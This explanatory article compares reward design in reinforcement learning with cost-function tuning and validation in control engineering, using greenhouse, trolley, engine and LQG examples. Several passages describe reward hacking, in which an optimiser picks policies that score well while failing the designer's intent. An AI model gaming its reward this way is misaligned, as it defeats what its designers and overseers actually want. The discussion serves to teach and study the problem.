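# Reward specification in reinforcement learning: from validating a design against a cost function to optimising it automatically

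## Costs, rewards and two ways of using them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical score called the reward. Reward specification means turning what a designer wants from the program into a rule that scores whatever it does. Control engineers, who design the automatic systems that steady aircraft, chemical plants and motors, have long used much the same kind of score, which they call a cost. An engineer who has found a controller with a low cost still inspects and tests it before accepting it. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the program's behaviour in whatever direction raises the score, without any such check of its own.

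### State, action, policy and cost

Suppose a computer runs the heater in a greenhouse that is at 17 degrees and should be at 20. The state is the information relevant to what happens next. In this example it is just the air temperature, though in a real greenhouse the warmth stored in the soil would matter too. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, require a state to include everything from the past that makes a difference to the future. An action is a choice the computer can make, here how many units of heat to supply over the next time step. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "supply one unit whenever the temperature is below 20". Control engineers call it a controller or a control law. A policy can also be random, giving each action a probability.

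Everything outside the decision-maker is the environment, which engineers call the plant. Sutton and Barto draw the boundary at the limit of what the learning program can change at will, so the heater is part of the environment even if it sits in the same box as the computer. The reward calculation is also part of the environment, because it defines the task and the program must not be free to alter it.

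Suppose the engineer scores each step by adding one point for each degree between 20 and the temperature at the end of the step, and half a point for each unit of heat supplied. This rule is a cost function, which assigns the system's behaviour a number that the controller is meant to keep small. In this example, one unit of heat warms the air by one degree and no heat escapes. A gradual policy supplies one unit at every step, while a fast policy supplies three units in the first step and none after that.

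| Step | Gradual: temperature | Gradual: cost | Fast: temperature | Fast: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 2.5 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 19 | 1.5 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.5 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | | 4.5 | | 1.5 |

The fast policy's total cost is three points lower. Reversing the signs turns the costs into rewards. The gradual policy then receives −2.5, −1.5 and −0.5, and the task is to maximise the sum.

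### Return and discounting

The sum of rewards over a run is the return. It comes to −4.5 for the gradual policy and −1.5 for the fast one, if every step counts equally. Often later rewards count for less. Sutton and Barto write the discounted return from time t onwards as

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

where each R is the reward at one step and γ (gamma), the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9 the gradual policy's return is −2.5 + 0.9 × (−1.5) + 0.81 × (−0.5), or −4.255. Working backwards gives the same figure, because each return equals the next reward plus γ times the return that follows it: −0.5 at the last step, −1.5 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −1.95 one step earlier, and −2.5 + 0.9 × (−1.95) = −4.255 at the start. Learning algorithms lean heavily on this relation, since it lets them estimate how good a state is from the states that come after it.

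One reason to discount is that some tasks never end. Without discounting, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to infinity, and so does a reward of 2, so the two can't be ranked by their totals. With γ below 1, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

The discount rate, γ, also changes what the score encourages. In an exercise, Sutton and Barto describe a robot that receives a reward of 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, without discounting, and that shows no sign of improving. The robot gains nothing by hurrying, because every escape is worth 1 however long it takes. With a γ of 0.9, escaping sooner is better, since an escape on the tenth step is worth 0.39 and one on the twentieth 0.14. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give a case where γ alone decides which policy is best. A program can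 repeat a loop that gives a reward of 1 and then 0, or one that gives 0 and then 2. The first loop is better if γ is below 0.5, and the second is better if γ is above it.

For a self-driving car that acts every tenth of a second, Knox calculates that a γ of 0.99 shrinks a reward to a tenth of its value within 22.9 seconds, so what happens a minute from now hardly counts. He advises designers to leave discounting out of any task with a natural end, partly because people do not judge outcomes that way. He also distinguishes the task's discount rate from the one an algorithm uses internally, which is often lower to keep learning stable. That lower rate moves the algorithm's objective further from the task as written.

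Most real systems involve chance, so the same policy can yield different returns on different runs. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) therefore score a policy by its expected return, which is its average return over runs from a given distribution of starting states. A designer can estimate this by running the policy many times and taking the mean. Any such score ranks all possible policies from worst to best. Knox and colleagues point out that even a perfect optimisation algorithm can do no better than the measure it optimises.

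### One quantity with two signs

If each cost is treated as a negative reward, the policy with the lowest total cost also has the highest return. A designer can therefore switch between costs and rewards without changing the problem's solution. *Comparative analysis of machine learning methods for active flow control* (Pino, Schena and colleagues, 2022), which covers problems such as reducing the drag behind a cylinder, uses a single formula for both fields. The formula adds a running term, which accumulates throughout the run, to a terminal term, which depends on the system's final state. Control theorists usually minimise this total as a cost, and reinforcement learning researchers maximise it as a payoff.

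The vocabulary is a bigger obstacle than the mathematics. Bertsekas (2019), in *Exact Dynamic Programming*, offers readers a dictionary between the two fields that runs from (a) to (z), and Knox and colleagues extend the comparison to utility theory and evolutionary algorithms. The entries that matter most are these:

| Idea | Control and planning | Reinforcement learning | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
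| What makes the decisions | Controller | Agent | |
| What it acts on | System or plant | Environment | |
| What it does at each step | Control | Action | |
| Number for one step | Cost of a stage | Reward, with the sign reversed | |
| Number for a whole run | Cost | Return, with the sign reversed | Utility; roughly, fitness |

Reversing the sign of a cost to make it a reward doesn't change the best policy, and neither does multiplying every reward by the same positive number. Adding a constant to every reward may change it. In a maze where each step costs one point until the robot gets out, the best policy is to take the shortest way to the exit. If the designer adds 2 to every reward, perhaps to avoid negative numbers, each step earns a point and the best policy is never to leave. Knox states that adding a constant does no harm provided that all possible runs from any given state have the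 same length. An endless discounted task meets this condition, and a constant c just adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every state.

People also use the two words with different expectations. Cost functions began as formulas that engineers selected to bring about a certain behaviour, according to Interconnects' *costs v rewards v preferences*, whereas researchers speak of rewards more loosely as signals that come from an environment or a game. The rules of chess supply something close to a reward, but for driving somebody has to design one. Knox and colleagues complain that writing on reinforcement learning often takes the reward as given and fixed, and they count only four paragraphs in the standard textbook on how to design one where no measure of performance already exists. Thinking of a reward as a cost helps to correct this, because it makes it harder to forget that somebody chose it.

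### The objective, the score and the test

In the greenhouse example, suppose seedlings suffer whenever the air warms by more than one degree in a step. The grower knows this but has never written it down, so the fast policy still scores better even though it kills the plants.

The intended objective is what the grower wants, healthy seedlings at a tolerable fuel bill, whether or not anyone has put it into words. The written score is the engineer's formula, which combines degrees and units of heat. An acceptance test is a check a finished design must pass before it goes into use, for instance that the temperature never rises by more than a degree per step. The three are easily confused in conversation because they all sound like "what the system is for". But a policy can be better by one standard and worse by another, as happens here with the score and the test.

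Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have drawn a similar distinction, reported in MacSurfer's *Google’s DeepMind asks what it means for AI to fail*. They separate the ideal specification (what the designers want), the design specification (the function that training optimises) and the revealed specification (how the system actually behaves). The ideal specification corresponds to the intended objective, and the design specification to the written score. An acceptance test compares the system's behaviour with the ideal specification without using the score.

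The same objective can be expressed by different reward functions. To train a cart to keep a pole upright, Sutton and Barto would accept a reward of 1 for every step on which the pole stays up, or a reward of −1 for each fall combined with discounting. Both make balancing for as long as possible the best policy. Other reward functions look just as reasonable but fail. Knox imagines a car that gets 1 point for each stretch of progress and loses 1 for a crash. A drive that covers four stretches and then crashes scores +3, while a car that stays parked scores 0, though almost anyone would prefer the parked car. A designer can find this fault without training anything, by writing down two drives, asking which one people prefer, and adding up the points.

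Practitioners of reinforcement learning do use tests apart from the reward. Knox and colleagues reviewed papers on self-driving and closely examined eight that used reward shaping, meaning extra reward added to guide learning. Most of the eight compared trained policies by measures other than return, and only three reported return at all. Separate measures are useful, but without the return a reader cannot tell why a policy failed or what to fix. If a car crashes often and its return is low, the algorithm may have failed to find a good policy, whereas a high return means that the algorithm worked and the reward is at fault.

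### Two workflows

An engineer who designs with a cost function works roughly as follows.

1. Write a cost function and find a controller that scores well on it.
2. Run the controller, in simulation or on the equipment, and test it against the requirements, including those that the cost leaves out.
3. Accept the design, reject it, or change the cost and go back to step 1.

In the greenhouse the fast policy would fail the inspection in step 2, and the engineer might add a penalty for each degree of warming beyond the first in any step. At one point per degree the fast policy costs 3.5 and still beats the gradual one at 4.5. At three points per degree it costs 7.5, and the gradual policy comes out best. The engineer could learn that one point was too few only from the seedlings, not from the formula. Even specialists often choose a cost by trial and error, according to *On the Computational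 Consequences of Cost Function Design in Nonlinear Optimal Control* (2022), which also examines how the choice affects the amount of computation needed to find a controller that keeps the system stable. Recht, a critic of relying on optimal control alone, asks what a designer should do with several goals rather than a single cost, and regards the method as one tool among others. In step 2, the designer checks the policy against the goals that the cost leaves out.

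Reinforcement learning runs a different loop.

1. Write a reward function.
2. Let the current policy act, and use the results to estimate its return.
3. Change the policy so that the estimated return goes up.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the return stops rising or the time for training runs out.

In the versions that Pino and colleagues describe, the policy is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Learning changes these weights so that the total reward grows from one run to the next, without checking whether anyone likes the result.

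The two ways of using a cost or reward differ in how much depends on the score between one human inspection and the next. Both involve people and computers. In linear-quadratic design, a standard method of control engineering, a computer finds the controller with the lowest cost. In reinforcement learning, practitioners watch the trained policy before using it and often rewrite the reward, which makes an outer loop of human revision around the algorithm's inner loop. But the inner loop can go through a great many policies that nobody looks at, and the algorithm selects among them by return alone. A policy may then score highly while doing badly at what the designer wanted, which researchers call reward hacking.

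A careful person proposing heating schedules by hand might never have suggested full heat from a cold start, so the missing penalty would have done no harm. An optimiser selects that schedule because it gets the best score. The engineer used to apply judgement twice, when writing the score and when reviewing the results. What happens to that judgement when the score is optimised?

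## How control engineers tune a design with a cost function

With the linear-quadratic regulator, the standard way to design a controller from a cost function, the engineer specifies the cost by choosing a few weights. *Kalman 1960*, an article on the origins of modern system theory, credits the method to Rudolf Kalman and dates it to 1960.

### Squared error plus squared effort

A regulator is a controller that holds a system at a chosen condition. The method assumes a linear plant, one whose state changes at a rate that is a weighted sum of the current deviations and the control actions:

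dx/dt = Ax + Bu

Here x is the list of deviations from the desired values, u is the list of control actions, and A and B are tables of fixed numbers. The cost is quadratic, which means that it adds up squares:

J = ∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt

Q and R hold the weights. If both matrices are diagonal, the expression in brackets is q₁x₁² + q₂x₂² + … + r₁u₁² + …, where each q penalises error in one variable and each r penalises the use of one actuator. Athans (1972) writes in *The Discrete Time Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Stochastic Control Problem* that most practical designs take this form because it lets the designer penalise each variable separately.

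The designer also decides which quantities go into the cost. In his lectures on linear systems, Hespanha distinguishes the measured outputs, which usually depend on the available sensors, from the controlled outputs, which the designer wants to make small. To penalise sudden movement, the designer can include a signal's rate of change as well as the signal itself.

Squares are an odd account of what anybody wants. They make an error of two metres four times as bad as an error of one, they treat very small errors as almost free, and they charge the same for stopping ten centimetres short of a wall as for going ten centimetres into it. Engineers put up with this because the resulting problem is easy to solve. For a linear plant and a quadratic cost, the best controller is a fixed table of gains, u = −Kx, which multiplies each deviation by a number and adds up the results. Lecture notes from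 MIT (2010) give the recipe. First find the matrix P that satisfies the algebraic Riccati equation,

0 = AᵀP + PA + Q − PBR⁻¹BᵀP

and then set K = R⁻¹BᵀP. Engineering software does both steps with a single command. Without these assumptions the general tool is dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the task through every state the system might be in. Athans ruled it out for realistic problems because no computer of 1972, or of the future he could foresee, had enough fast memory.

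### Choosing the first weights

Since scaling the whole cost changes nothing, only the ratios between weights matter. But the ratios are hard to guess, because the weights multiply quantities in different units. Nobody has an intuition about how many squared metres are worth one squared metre per second. A common starting point, which Hespanha offers as a simple choice, is Bryson's rule:

qᵢ = 1 / (largest acceptable value of xᵢ)²

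rⱼ = 1 / (largest acceptable value of uⱼ)²

Each term in the cost then equals 1 when its variable reaches its limit, whatever the units. Engineers are likely to have the limits that the rule requires, such as how far off the position may be and how hard the motor may work.

Athans reports that designers usually set the weights from experience and by running simulations with different trial values, and that there is no universal agreement on how to do it. He adds that larger weights on error raise the gains and make the system return to its target faster, while larger weights on effort lower the gains and slow it down. In a task with a fixed end, a larger weight on the final error raises the gains near the end.

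### A trolley that learns its position late

Suppose a trolley runs on a straight track and its motor obeys speed commands immediately. If x is its distance in metres from a mark and u is its speed, the plant is dx/dt = u. The engineer can accept an error of at most 25 centimetres and a speed of at most 1 metre per second. Bryson's rule gives a weight of q = 1/0.25² = 16 on x² and r = 1 on u², so the cost is the integral of 16x² + u².

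The best controller for this plant takes only two lines of algebra. For any q and r, let k = √(q/r). Because dx/dt = u,

q x² + r u² = r(u + kx)² − d/dt (√(qr) x²)

as multiplying out the right-hand side confirms. Integrating over a run that starts at x₀ and ends at the mark gives

J = √(qr) x₀² + ∫ r(u + kx)² dt

The first term depends only on where the trolley starts. The second can't be negative and is zero when u = −kx at every moment, so this control law is optimal. The Riccati equation gives the same answer. With A = 0 and B = 1, it reduces to p² = qr, so the gain p/r is √(q/r).

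With q/r at 16, the gain k is 4, so the trolley moves towards the mark at a speed four times its distance from it. The distance shrinks as e^(−4t) and falls to 2% of its starting value, a usual definition of having settled, after about 3.9/k seconds, or just under one second. From 25 centimetres away, the trolley sets off at 1 metre per second. From a metre away, it would set off at 4 metres per second, far over the limit, because Bryson's rule uses limits to set the weights in the cost function but does not enforce them.

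Now the engineer runs the trolley. Its position comes from a camera, and the images take half a second to process, a delay the model left out. The trolley starts at rest 25 centimetres from the mark. For the first half second the controller still receives the starting position, so it keeps commanding full speed, and the trolley runs through the mark to 25 centimetres on the other side. At 0.75 seconds it is 37.5 centimetres past the mark. At 1.7 seconds it is back on the starting side, 52 centimetres from the mark. Each swing is about 38% wider than the last.

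A loop of this kind is stable only if the gain multiplied by the delay is below π/2, or about 1.57. Here the product is 4 × 0.5 = 2, so the loop is unstable. Starting closer to the mark would not help, because the swings grow in the same proportion however small they start.

Engineers often measure the distance from instability as a phase margin. This is the additional lag, in degrees of a cycle, that the loop could tolerate at the frequency where a signal going round it comes back at its original size. For the trolley the margin is 90° minus the product of gain and delay, converted from radians to degrees. The engineer lowers the weight on error and tries again:

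| q/r | Gain k | Settling time without delay | Gain × delay | Phase margin with delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 1.0 s | 2.0 | −25° (unstable) |
| 9 | 3 | 1.3 s | 1.5 | 4° |
| 4 | 2 | 2.0 s | 1.0 | 33° |
| 1 | 1 | 3.9 s | 0.5 | 61° |

At a ratio of 9 the trolley is barely stable and would swing back and forth for a long time. An engineer who wants room for other surprises might choose a ratio of 1, which has a margin of about 61° and a nominal settling time of 3.9 seconds. The delayed trolley settles faster than that, overshooting the mark by about a centimetre and staying within half a centimetre of it after roughly 2.5 seconds.

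In the model without the delay, the fast law is optimal for the cost 16x² + u² and the slow law for x² + u². Scoring either law with the other's cost in the same model gives a little over twice the minimum. These calculations are correct. However, the fast law is the best possible controller for a trolley whose position is measured instantly, and the engineer's trolley has a measurement delay.

The engineer could instead have kept the old weights and had the controller add up its own commands over the past half second to work out where the trolley is now. A gain of 4 would then work again, provided that the delay really is half a second. Changing the weights is less work and depends less on knowing the delay, but it corrects for a fault in the model by changing what looks like a statement of preferences. The new weights penalise an error of one metre as much as a speed of one metre per second,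 although the engineer's view of acceptable errors has not changed, so anyone who later reads the weights of a well-tuned regulator as a record of what its designer cared about will be misled.

With more than one state, the designer also has to know which weight to change. In lecture slides by Chen, the control input sets an object's acceleration instead of its speed, and the cost function penalises only position and effort. Raising the weight on effort sixteenfold only halves the speed of the response, and does not change its shape. An object that starts from rest overshoots by about 4% of its starting distance whatever the weight on effort, so a designer who wants less overshoot would have to add a penalty on velocity.

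### What "optimal" proves

If both trolley laws are optimal, which laws aren't? In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) started from a controller and looked for every cost that would make it optimal, reversing the usual problem of finding the best controller for a given cost. He assumed a linear plant that does not change over time, a single control input, a controller that can measure the whole state, and a quadratic cost with constant weights.

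Kalman's answer uses the return difference. If you cut the feedback loop at one point, send in a wave of size 1, and subtract the wave that comes back, the size of what is left is the return difference at that wave's frequency. Kalman proved that a stable control law is optimal for some cost of this kind if and only if the return difference is at least 1 at every frequency. He linked this result to an older view of feedback as a way to make a system less sensitive to variations in its components.

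For the trolley without a delay, the squared magnitude of the return difference is 1 + k²/ω² at frequency ω. This exceeds 1 for every positive gain k, so every gain that brings the trolley back to the mark, whether 1 or 100, is optimal for some weights. Calling a controller for this plant optimal therefore means only that it drives the trolley towards the mark.

On other plants the condition is more restrictive. When the controller sets acceleration, as in Chen's example, the law u = −k₁x − k₂v, where x is position and v is velocity, meets Kalman's condition only if k₂² is at least 2k₁. This excludes every law that overshoots by more than about 4% when starting from rest. Optimality therefore rules out designs that oscillate badly. It also gives the regulator generous stability margins on its model, though these can vanish once the controller has to estimate states it can't measure.

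These results hold for the model. With the camera delay, the return difference of the slow trolley law drops to about 0.68 for waves with a two-second period, so the law would fail Kalman's test even though it passed the engineer's. Kalman's theorem does not strictly apply here, however, because he assumed that the controller sees the current state.

The condition also depends on which costs are allowed. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that if the cost may include products of state and control, every linear feedback law without memory is optimal for some quadratic cost. The trolley shows how little this takes. For any number c, consider the cost

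∫ (u + cx)² dt = ∫ (u² + 2cxu + c²x²) dt

The cost can't be negative, and the law u = −cx brings it to zero. If c is −1, the cost is still zero even though the trolley runs away from the mark faster and faster. Kreindler and Jameson extended the result to controllers with memory by adding derivatives of the control to the cost. Unless the cost is restricted in some way, then, any controller can be called optimal.

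Engineers were already arguing about whether the method was useful in practice. In *Good, bad, or optimal?*, Rosenbrock and McMorran (1971) examined the proposal to use quadratic optimal control to keep industrial plants close to a steady operating condition. They argued that such control is usually not feasible, and that it can have serious defects where it is.

Their note begins on the journal page where a long defence of the method ends. That defence, *The role and use of the stochastic linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem* (Athans, 1971), presented quadratic costs as part of a systematic way to design controllers for nonlinear, uncertain plants. The next year, Athans restated the case in discrete time for economists and explained where he thought the quadratic terms come from.

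Athans uses two costs. The first is whatever function best expresses the requirements of the task, and it need not be quadratic. Minimising it gives an ideal path for the system to follow. The real system will drift off that path, so the designer needs a second controller to correct the deviations, which Athans designs using a linear approximation of the plant. The approximation omits terms that grow with the square of the deviations. The second cost penalises squared deviations, which keeps both the deviations and the omitted terms small. On this account, the quadratic cost serves to keep the linear model accurate and need not describe anybody's preferences. Athans adds that a designer who preferred quadratic models could justify a cubic cost in the same way, but there may be no reason to do so because the linear-quadratic problem has such a convenient solution.

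This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody really wants to minimise a sum of squares, but it doesn't help with the trolley. The missing delay does not shrink as the trolley gets closer to the mark, so no weight on squared error makes the model more accurate. Athans recognised a similar limit for plants with unknown parameters. He wrote that a controller can push the state back towards its intended path but cannot influence how far the parameters are from their assumed values, and that the design may be unsatisfactory if they are far off.

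Athans also showed that designers can use a cost function to compare purchases before building anything, as well as to produce a controller. Once the weights are fixed, the lowest achievable cost splits into separate terms for the current deviation, the current uncertainty about the state, future disturbances and future measurement error. Doubling the money spent on a sensor might double the accuracy of the state estimates but improve the control by only a few per cent, in which case better actuators or a better model might be a wiser purchase. These percentages are meaningful only if the weights are, however, and Athans begins the example by assuming that somebody has already chosen them.

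He admits that there is no systematic procedure for choosing the weights. He divides the design into thirteen steps. In seven of them, including the choice of weights, the designer translates a physical problem into mathematics, and the other six are mechanical. He warns that "if we ask precise but stupid questions, we shall get precise but stupid answers". He blames some unsuccessful designs on engineers who let one group choose the control weights and another the noise model because the mathematics allowed the two problems to be solved separately.

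The two sides were therefore closer than their titles suggest. Rosenbrock and McMorran were writing about industrial plants, and Athans concedes that chemical processes are much harder to model than aircraft and spacecraft. He gives this as one reason why most of the method's successes up to then had been in aerospace. He also accepts that engineers can seldom measure every state, which the basic regulator requires. He argues that the cost function gives a designer a few parameters to adjust, with predictable effects, and a fast way to compute the rest. This argument is convincing, and it does not depend on the claim that the resulting controller is the best one for the job, since evidence for that claim has to come from trying the controller out.

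### Learning the cost from the person who tunes

Tuning by hand remained common long after computers became cheap. Lei, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Driven Controller Tuning via Derivative-Free Reinforcement Learning*, list manual trial and error among the most common strategies and describe it as slow, laborious and prone to stop at a mediocre result. They also criticise the usual practice of fitting a model before designing a controller, because the model that predicts best does not necessarily lead to the best control. They instead have a program search for the controller's settings against a second cost function, which measures how the complete system performs and can include whatever the users care about.

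But experienced tuners often can't write that second cost, even though they know a good response when they see one. In *Tuning of multivariable model predictive controllers through expert bandit feedback*, Ira, Manzie and colleagues (2020) tried to recover the unwritten cost from an expert's grades. The team, from the University of Melbourne and Toyota, worked on the air supply of a diesel engine. The controller adjusts a throttle, a valve that recirculates exhaust gas and the vanes of a turbine so that the intake pressure and the proportion of recirculated exhaust follow their targets. Often they can't both match their targets exactly, so a person called a calibrator decides how much accuracy to give up in one for the other.

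The engine uses model predictive control. At each step, the controller computes the best sequence of actions over a short future period and applies only the first. The cost function is quadratic, like the regulator's, with two four-by-four matrices of weights for the states and a three-by-three matrix for the actions. If the matrices are symmetric, they contain 26 independent weights. The engine's operating range is divided into regions, twelve in the team's illustration, each with its own controller. Calibrators find the weights hard to set because no single weight has an obvious relation to the shape of the response.

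Ira and colleagues replace the tuner's judgement in four steps.

1. Show the expert plots of how the two outputs respond to a sudden change of target, and ask for a numerical grade for each pair.
2. Reduce each plot to a few features: undershoot, overshoot, settling time and the error that remains at the end.
3. Fit a function that predicts the grade from the features.
4. Let an optimisation program adjust the controller's weights until the predicted grade is as good as possible.

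The team can draw artificial responses instead of plotting those of a real controller. This takes less effort and lets them cover particular kinds of behaviour more densely. They can even include responses that no controller could produce, because they only need the expert's opinion of each plot.

The system now has two cost functions. The controller uses the quadratic one, with a simplified model, because a computer can minimise it quickly. The learned one scores the finished response on a more detailed simulation, in place of the calibrator. This arrangement is clearer than the trolley engineer's, where a single set of weights had to express the preferences and also compensate for the model's faults.

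Ira and colleagues say that the learned cost is an approximation of an approximation. It is fitted to an expert's grades, which reflect the expert's sense of the real balance of costs and benefits. Grading takes an expert's time, so the grades may be few and the fit poor. The team also assumes that the expert applies the same standard at every engine speed and load. They call this a limitation for industrial use, since a calibrator may want more torque in some conditions than in others, and they propose collecting more grades to address it. They describe their experimental results as promising.

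Ira and colleagues count differences in calibrators' experience and taste among the drawbacks of tuning by hand. A cost function fitted to one expert's grades applies that expert's taste consistently, but it doesn't show whether another calibrator would agree. It is also limited to what the plots contain. A controller can have excellent overshoot and settling time yet become unstable with half a second of unexpected delay, and none of the features the team extracts measures how close a controller is to instability.

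## What validation checks that the cost function leaves out

An expert who grades a response plot judges one run of one model. Before engineers put a controller into service, they also check what happens when the model, the equipment or the operator changes. Verification means checking that a design meets its written requirements, and validation means checking that it does what its users need. NASA's systems engineering handbook treats them as separate processes.

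A greenhouse controller that stays within the required limit of one degree of warming per step passes verification. If the seedlings die because the heater dries the air, the controller fails validation, and the fault lies in the requirement. NASA warns in *Product Realization* that many systems pass verification and then fail at some critical point in validation, which causes delay, rework and sometimes a compromise with the customer. To prevent this, it advises engineers to describe, early in the project, how people will operate the finished system.

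### Step responses and stability margins

Engineers usually start by comparing the step response, the kind of plot that the engine expert graded, with written limits. *MIL-DTL-9490E*, an American military specification for aircraft flight control systems, sets many of these limits. An autopilot holding the aircraft's attitude must keep pitch within half a degree and roll within one degree. After a five-degree disturbance, it must return to that accuracy within three seconds in a fighter and five seconds in less agile aircraft. When it turns to a new heading with the flaps up, it may overshoot by at most 1.5 degrees. Most oscillations must have a damping ratio of at least 0.3. In the simplest kind of oscillating response, that ratio means an overshoot of about 37% and swings that shrink to about a seventh of their size with each full cycle.

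A quadratic cost can't enforce a limit on overshoot, because it adds up squared errors over time. A heading error of 2 degrees for one second and an error of 1 degree for four seconds both add 4 to the integral of squared error, but only the 2-degree error breaks the 1.5-degree limit. The specification does use an average of squared errors for flight in turbulence, where it limits the root-mean-square error to 5 degrees in pitch and 10 in roll.

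A good step response in simulation describes only the simulated model. Stability margins measure how far the real plant can depart from that model before the loop becomes unstable. Besides the phase margin, engineers check the gain margin, the factor by which the loop's gain, or strength, can change before stability is lost. Designers of flight controls usually require a phase margin of 45 degrees and a gain margin of 6 decibels, so the loop must stay stable if its gain doubles or halves. The previous section's trolley, with its camera delay, passes both tests at a weight ratio of 1 and fails both at a ratio of 4. A cost computed on a nominal model, the engineer's single best description of the plant, contains no information about either margin, because the gain and the delay never change in that model.

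### Random simulation, hardware and trials

A margin describes one change at a time, but a real aircraft may be heavier than its designers assumed and also have slower actuators and noisier sensors. Engineers test such combinations with Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for every uncertain parameter, runs the controller, records whether it met the requirements, and repeats this thousands of times. If n independent runs produce no failures, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, or about 0.3% for 1,000 runs.

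That figure holds only for the simulator's equations and the distribution from which the computer drew the parameters. Randomly varying masses and friction coefficients will not reveal a delay that nobody modelled. Engineers therefore replace parts of the simulation with equipment, for example by connecting the real flight computer to a simulated aircraft. This can expose late measurements, rounding errors, motors that reach their limits and signals with the wrong sign.

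According to NASA, testing real equipment takes more resources than any other method of verification, but the agency relies on analysis and simulation mainly when there is no prototype to test. Its engineers test each new design once at the extremes of the environment it will meet, then run a smaller set of checks on every unit to catch faults in workmanship.

Engineers run trials on components first, then on assemblies, then on the whole system. Parts that work separately can still fail together, perhaps because one sends data in different units from those another uses. NASA therefore recommends a final end-to-end test before launch, on the actual flight equipment in its flight configuration if possible. It also wants the people who take part in trials to match the eventual users in size, skill, training and even clothing. For instance, engineers can check that a pilot can reach every control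 by having one carry out flight tasks in a cockpit mock-up. In validation, typical users then use the product under realistic conditions.

When a result differs from what the engineers expected, they stop and work out whether the product or the test was at fault. If they change the product, they may have to repeat tests it had already passed. NASA also requires reused products to pass validation again for each new system, however well they performed in the old one.

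### An optimal controller without guaranteed margins

Optimality guarantees good margins for a linear-quadratic regulator that measures every state, so engineers could skip the margin tests there. The guarantee follows from Kalman's condition that the return difference is at least 1 at every frequency. At each frequency, the size and phase of the wave that comes back round the loop give a point in a plane, and these points form a curve. The loop is on the edge of instability when the curve passes through −1, where the wave sustains itself. Kalman's condition keeps the whole curve at least a distance of 1 from that point.

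A returning wave of size 1 must then be at least 60 degrees away from −1, so the phase margin is at least 60 degrees. The curve also can't cross the horizontal axis between −2 and 0, so the gain can fall by anything less than half, or rise without limit, without the curve reaching −1. Molander and Willems attribute all of these guarantees to Kalman's inequality in *Synthesis of State Feedback Control Laws*.

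Controllers that can't measure every state often use a Kalman filter, which runs a copy of the model alongside the plant and corrects the copy whenever the measurements differ from its predictions. If the noise is Gaussian, combining the best filter with the best regulator gives the lowest possible average cost. Engineers call this combination a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller. Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that such controllers have no guaranteed stability margins.

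Doyle's counterexample has two states, one control and one measurement:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + mu + w

y = x₁ + v

Here w is a random disturbance of intensity σ, v is measurement noise of intensity 1, and m is the strength of the actuator. The designer assumes m is 1. The cost is the integral of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The best control law is u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), where hats mark estimates and f = 2 + √(4 + q). The best filter corrects both estimates by d times the error in its prediction of y, where d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

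To find out whether the loop is stable for other values of m, write down its characteristic polynomial, whose roots determine how disturbances grow or die away:

s⁴ + (d + f − 4)s³ + (df − 2d − 2f + 6)s² + (d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df)s + 1 + (1 − m)df

The loop can be stable only if every coefficient is positive. The last one, 1 + (1 − m)df, is positive only while m is below 1 + 1/(df). If the controller could measure both states, the polynomial would be s² + (mf − 2)s + 1, and the loop would be stable for every m above 2/f. Putting in numbers shows how much the estimator changes:

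| q and σ | f and d | Stable values of m, both states measured | m must stay below, states estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | above 0.2 | 1.01 |
| 9,600 | 100 | above 0.02 | 1.0001 |
| 99,960,000 | 10,000 | above 0.0002 | 1.00000001 |

With f and d at 10, the full-state regulator would stay stable with an actuator ten times too strong, while the LQG controller becomes unstable if the actuator is 1% too strong. The LQG loop's return difference for a constant signal is 1/(1 + df), or about 0.01, whereas Kalman's condition requires at least 1. *no gain margins lqg* (2017) shows that with f and d at 10,000, an error of one part in a million destabilises the loop. The exact limit is one part in a hundred million. All of these controllers minimise their cost exactly, but that cost is calculated for an actuator of exactly the right strength (m = 1).

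The margins in the table shrink as the designer puts more weight on error or assumes a larger disturbance. Doyle said that control engineers had often seen both changes as informal ways to make a design less sensitive. He concluded that LQG designers must test the margins of each design, as their more traditional colleagues do.

The example is extreme, because the plant is unstable without control and the same disturbance affects both states equally. An actuator 6.25% too strong always destabilises the loop, whatever the weights, because f and d are always above 4. Doyle wrote that stable plants with vanishing margins are easy to construct, but he did not include one in his note. As a remedy, he suggested designing the filter for invented noise, so that it is no longer optimal for the real noise. In his example, if the invented noise is large and enters only where the control does, the margins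 approach those of the full-state regulator, but the estimates get worse.

### A margin that was optimised too far

Since the cost in Doyle's example doesn't measure robustness, an obvious response is to optimise robustness itself. By the 1990s control engineers had several methods for doing so. In *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997) used examples to show that these methods can produce what they called fragile controllers, which become unstable after tiny changes to their own coefficients. Designers have to worry about such changes because computers round numbers and electronic components vary.

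Moreira and Basilio, in *Fragility problem revisited*, later reworked the examples. In one of them the plant is unstable, with the transfer function

G(s) = (s − 1)/(s² − s − 2)

and the designer wants the largest possible upper gain margin. The optimised controller tolerates an increase in gain by a factor of 3.5. But the loop becomes unstable if the gain falls to 0.9992 of its intended value, a drop of less than a tenth of a per cent, and its phase margin is 0.17 degrees. For this plant to be stable, the curve of returning waves has to circle the point −1. Moving the curve to the right gives the gain more room to rise and less room to fall, and the optimiser had a reason to care only about the rise.

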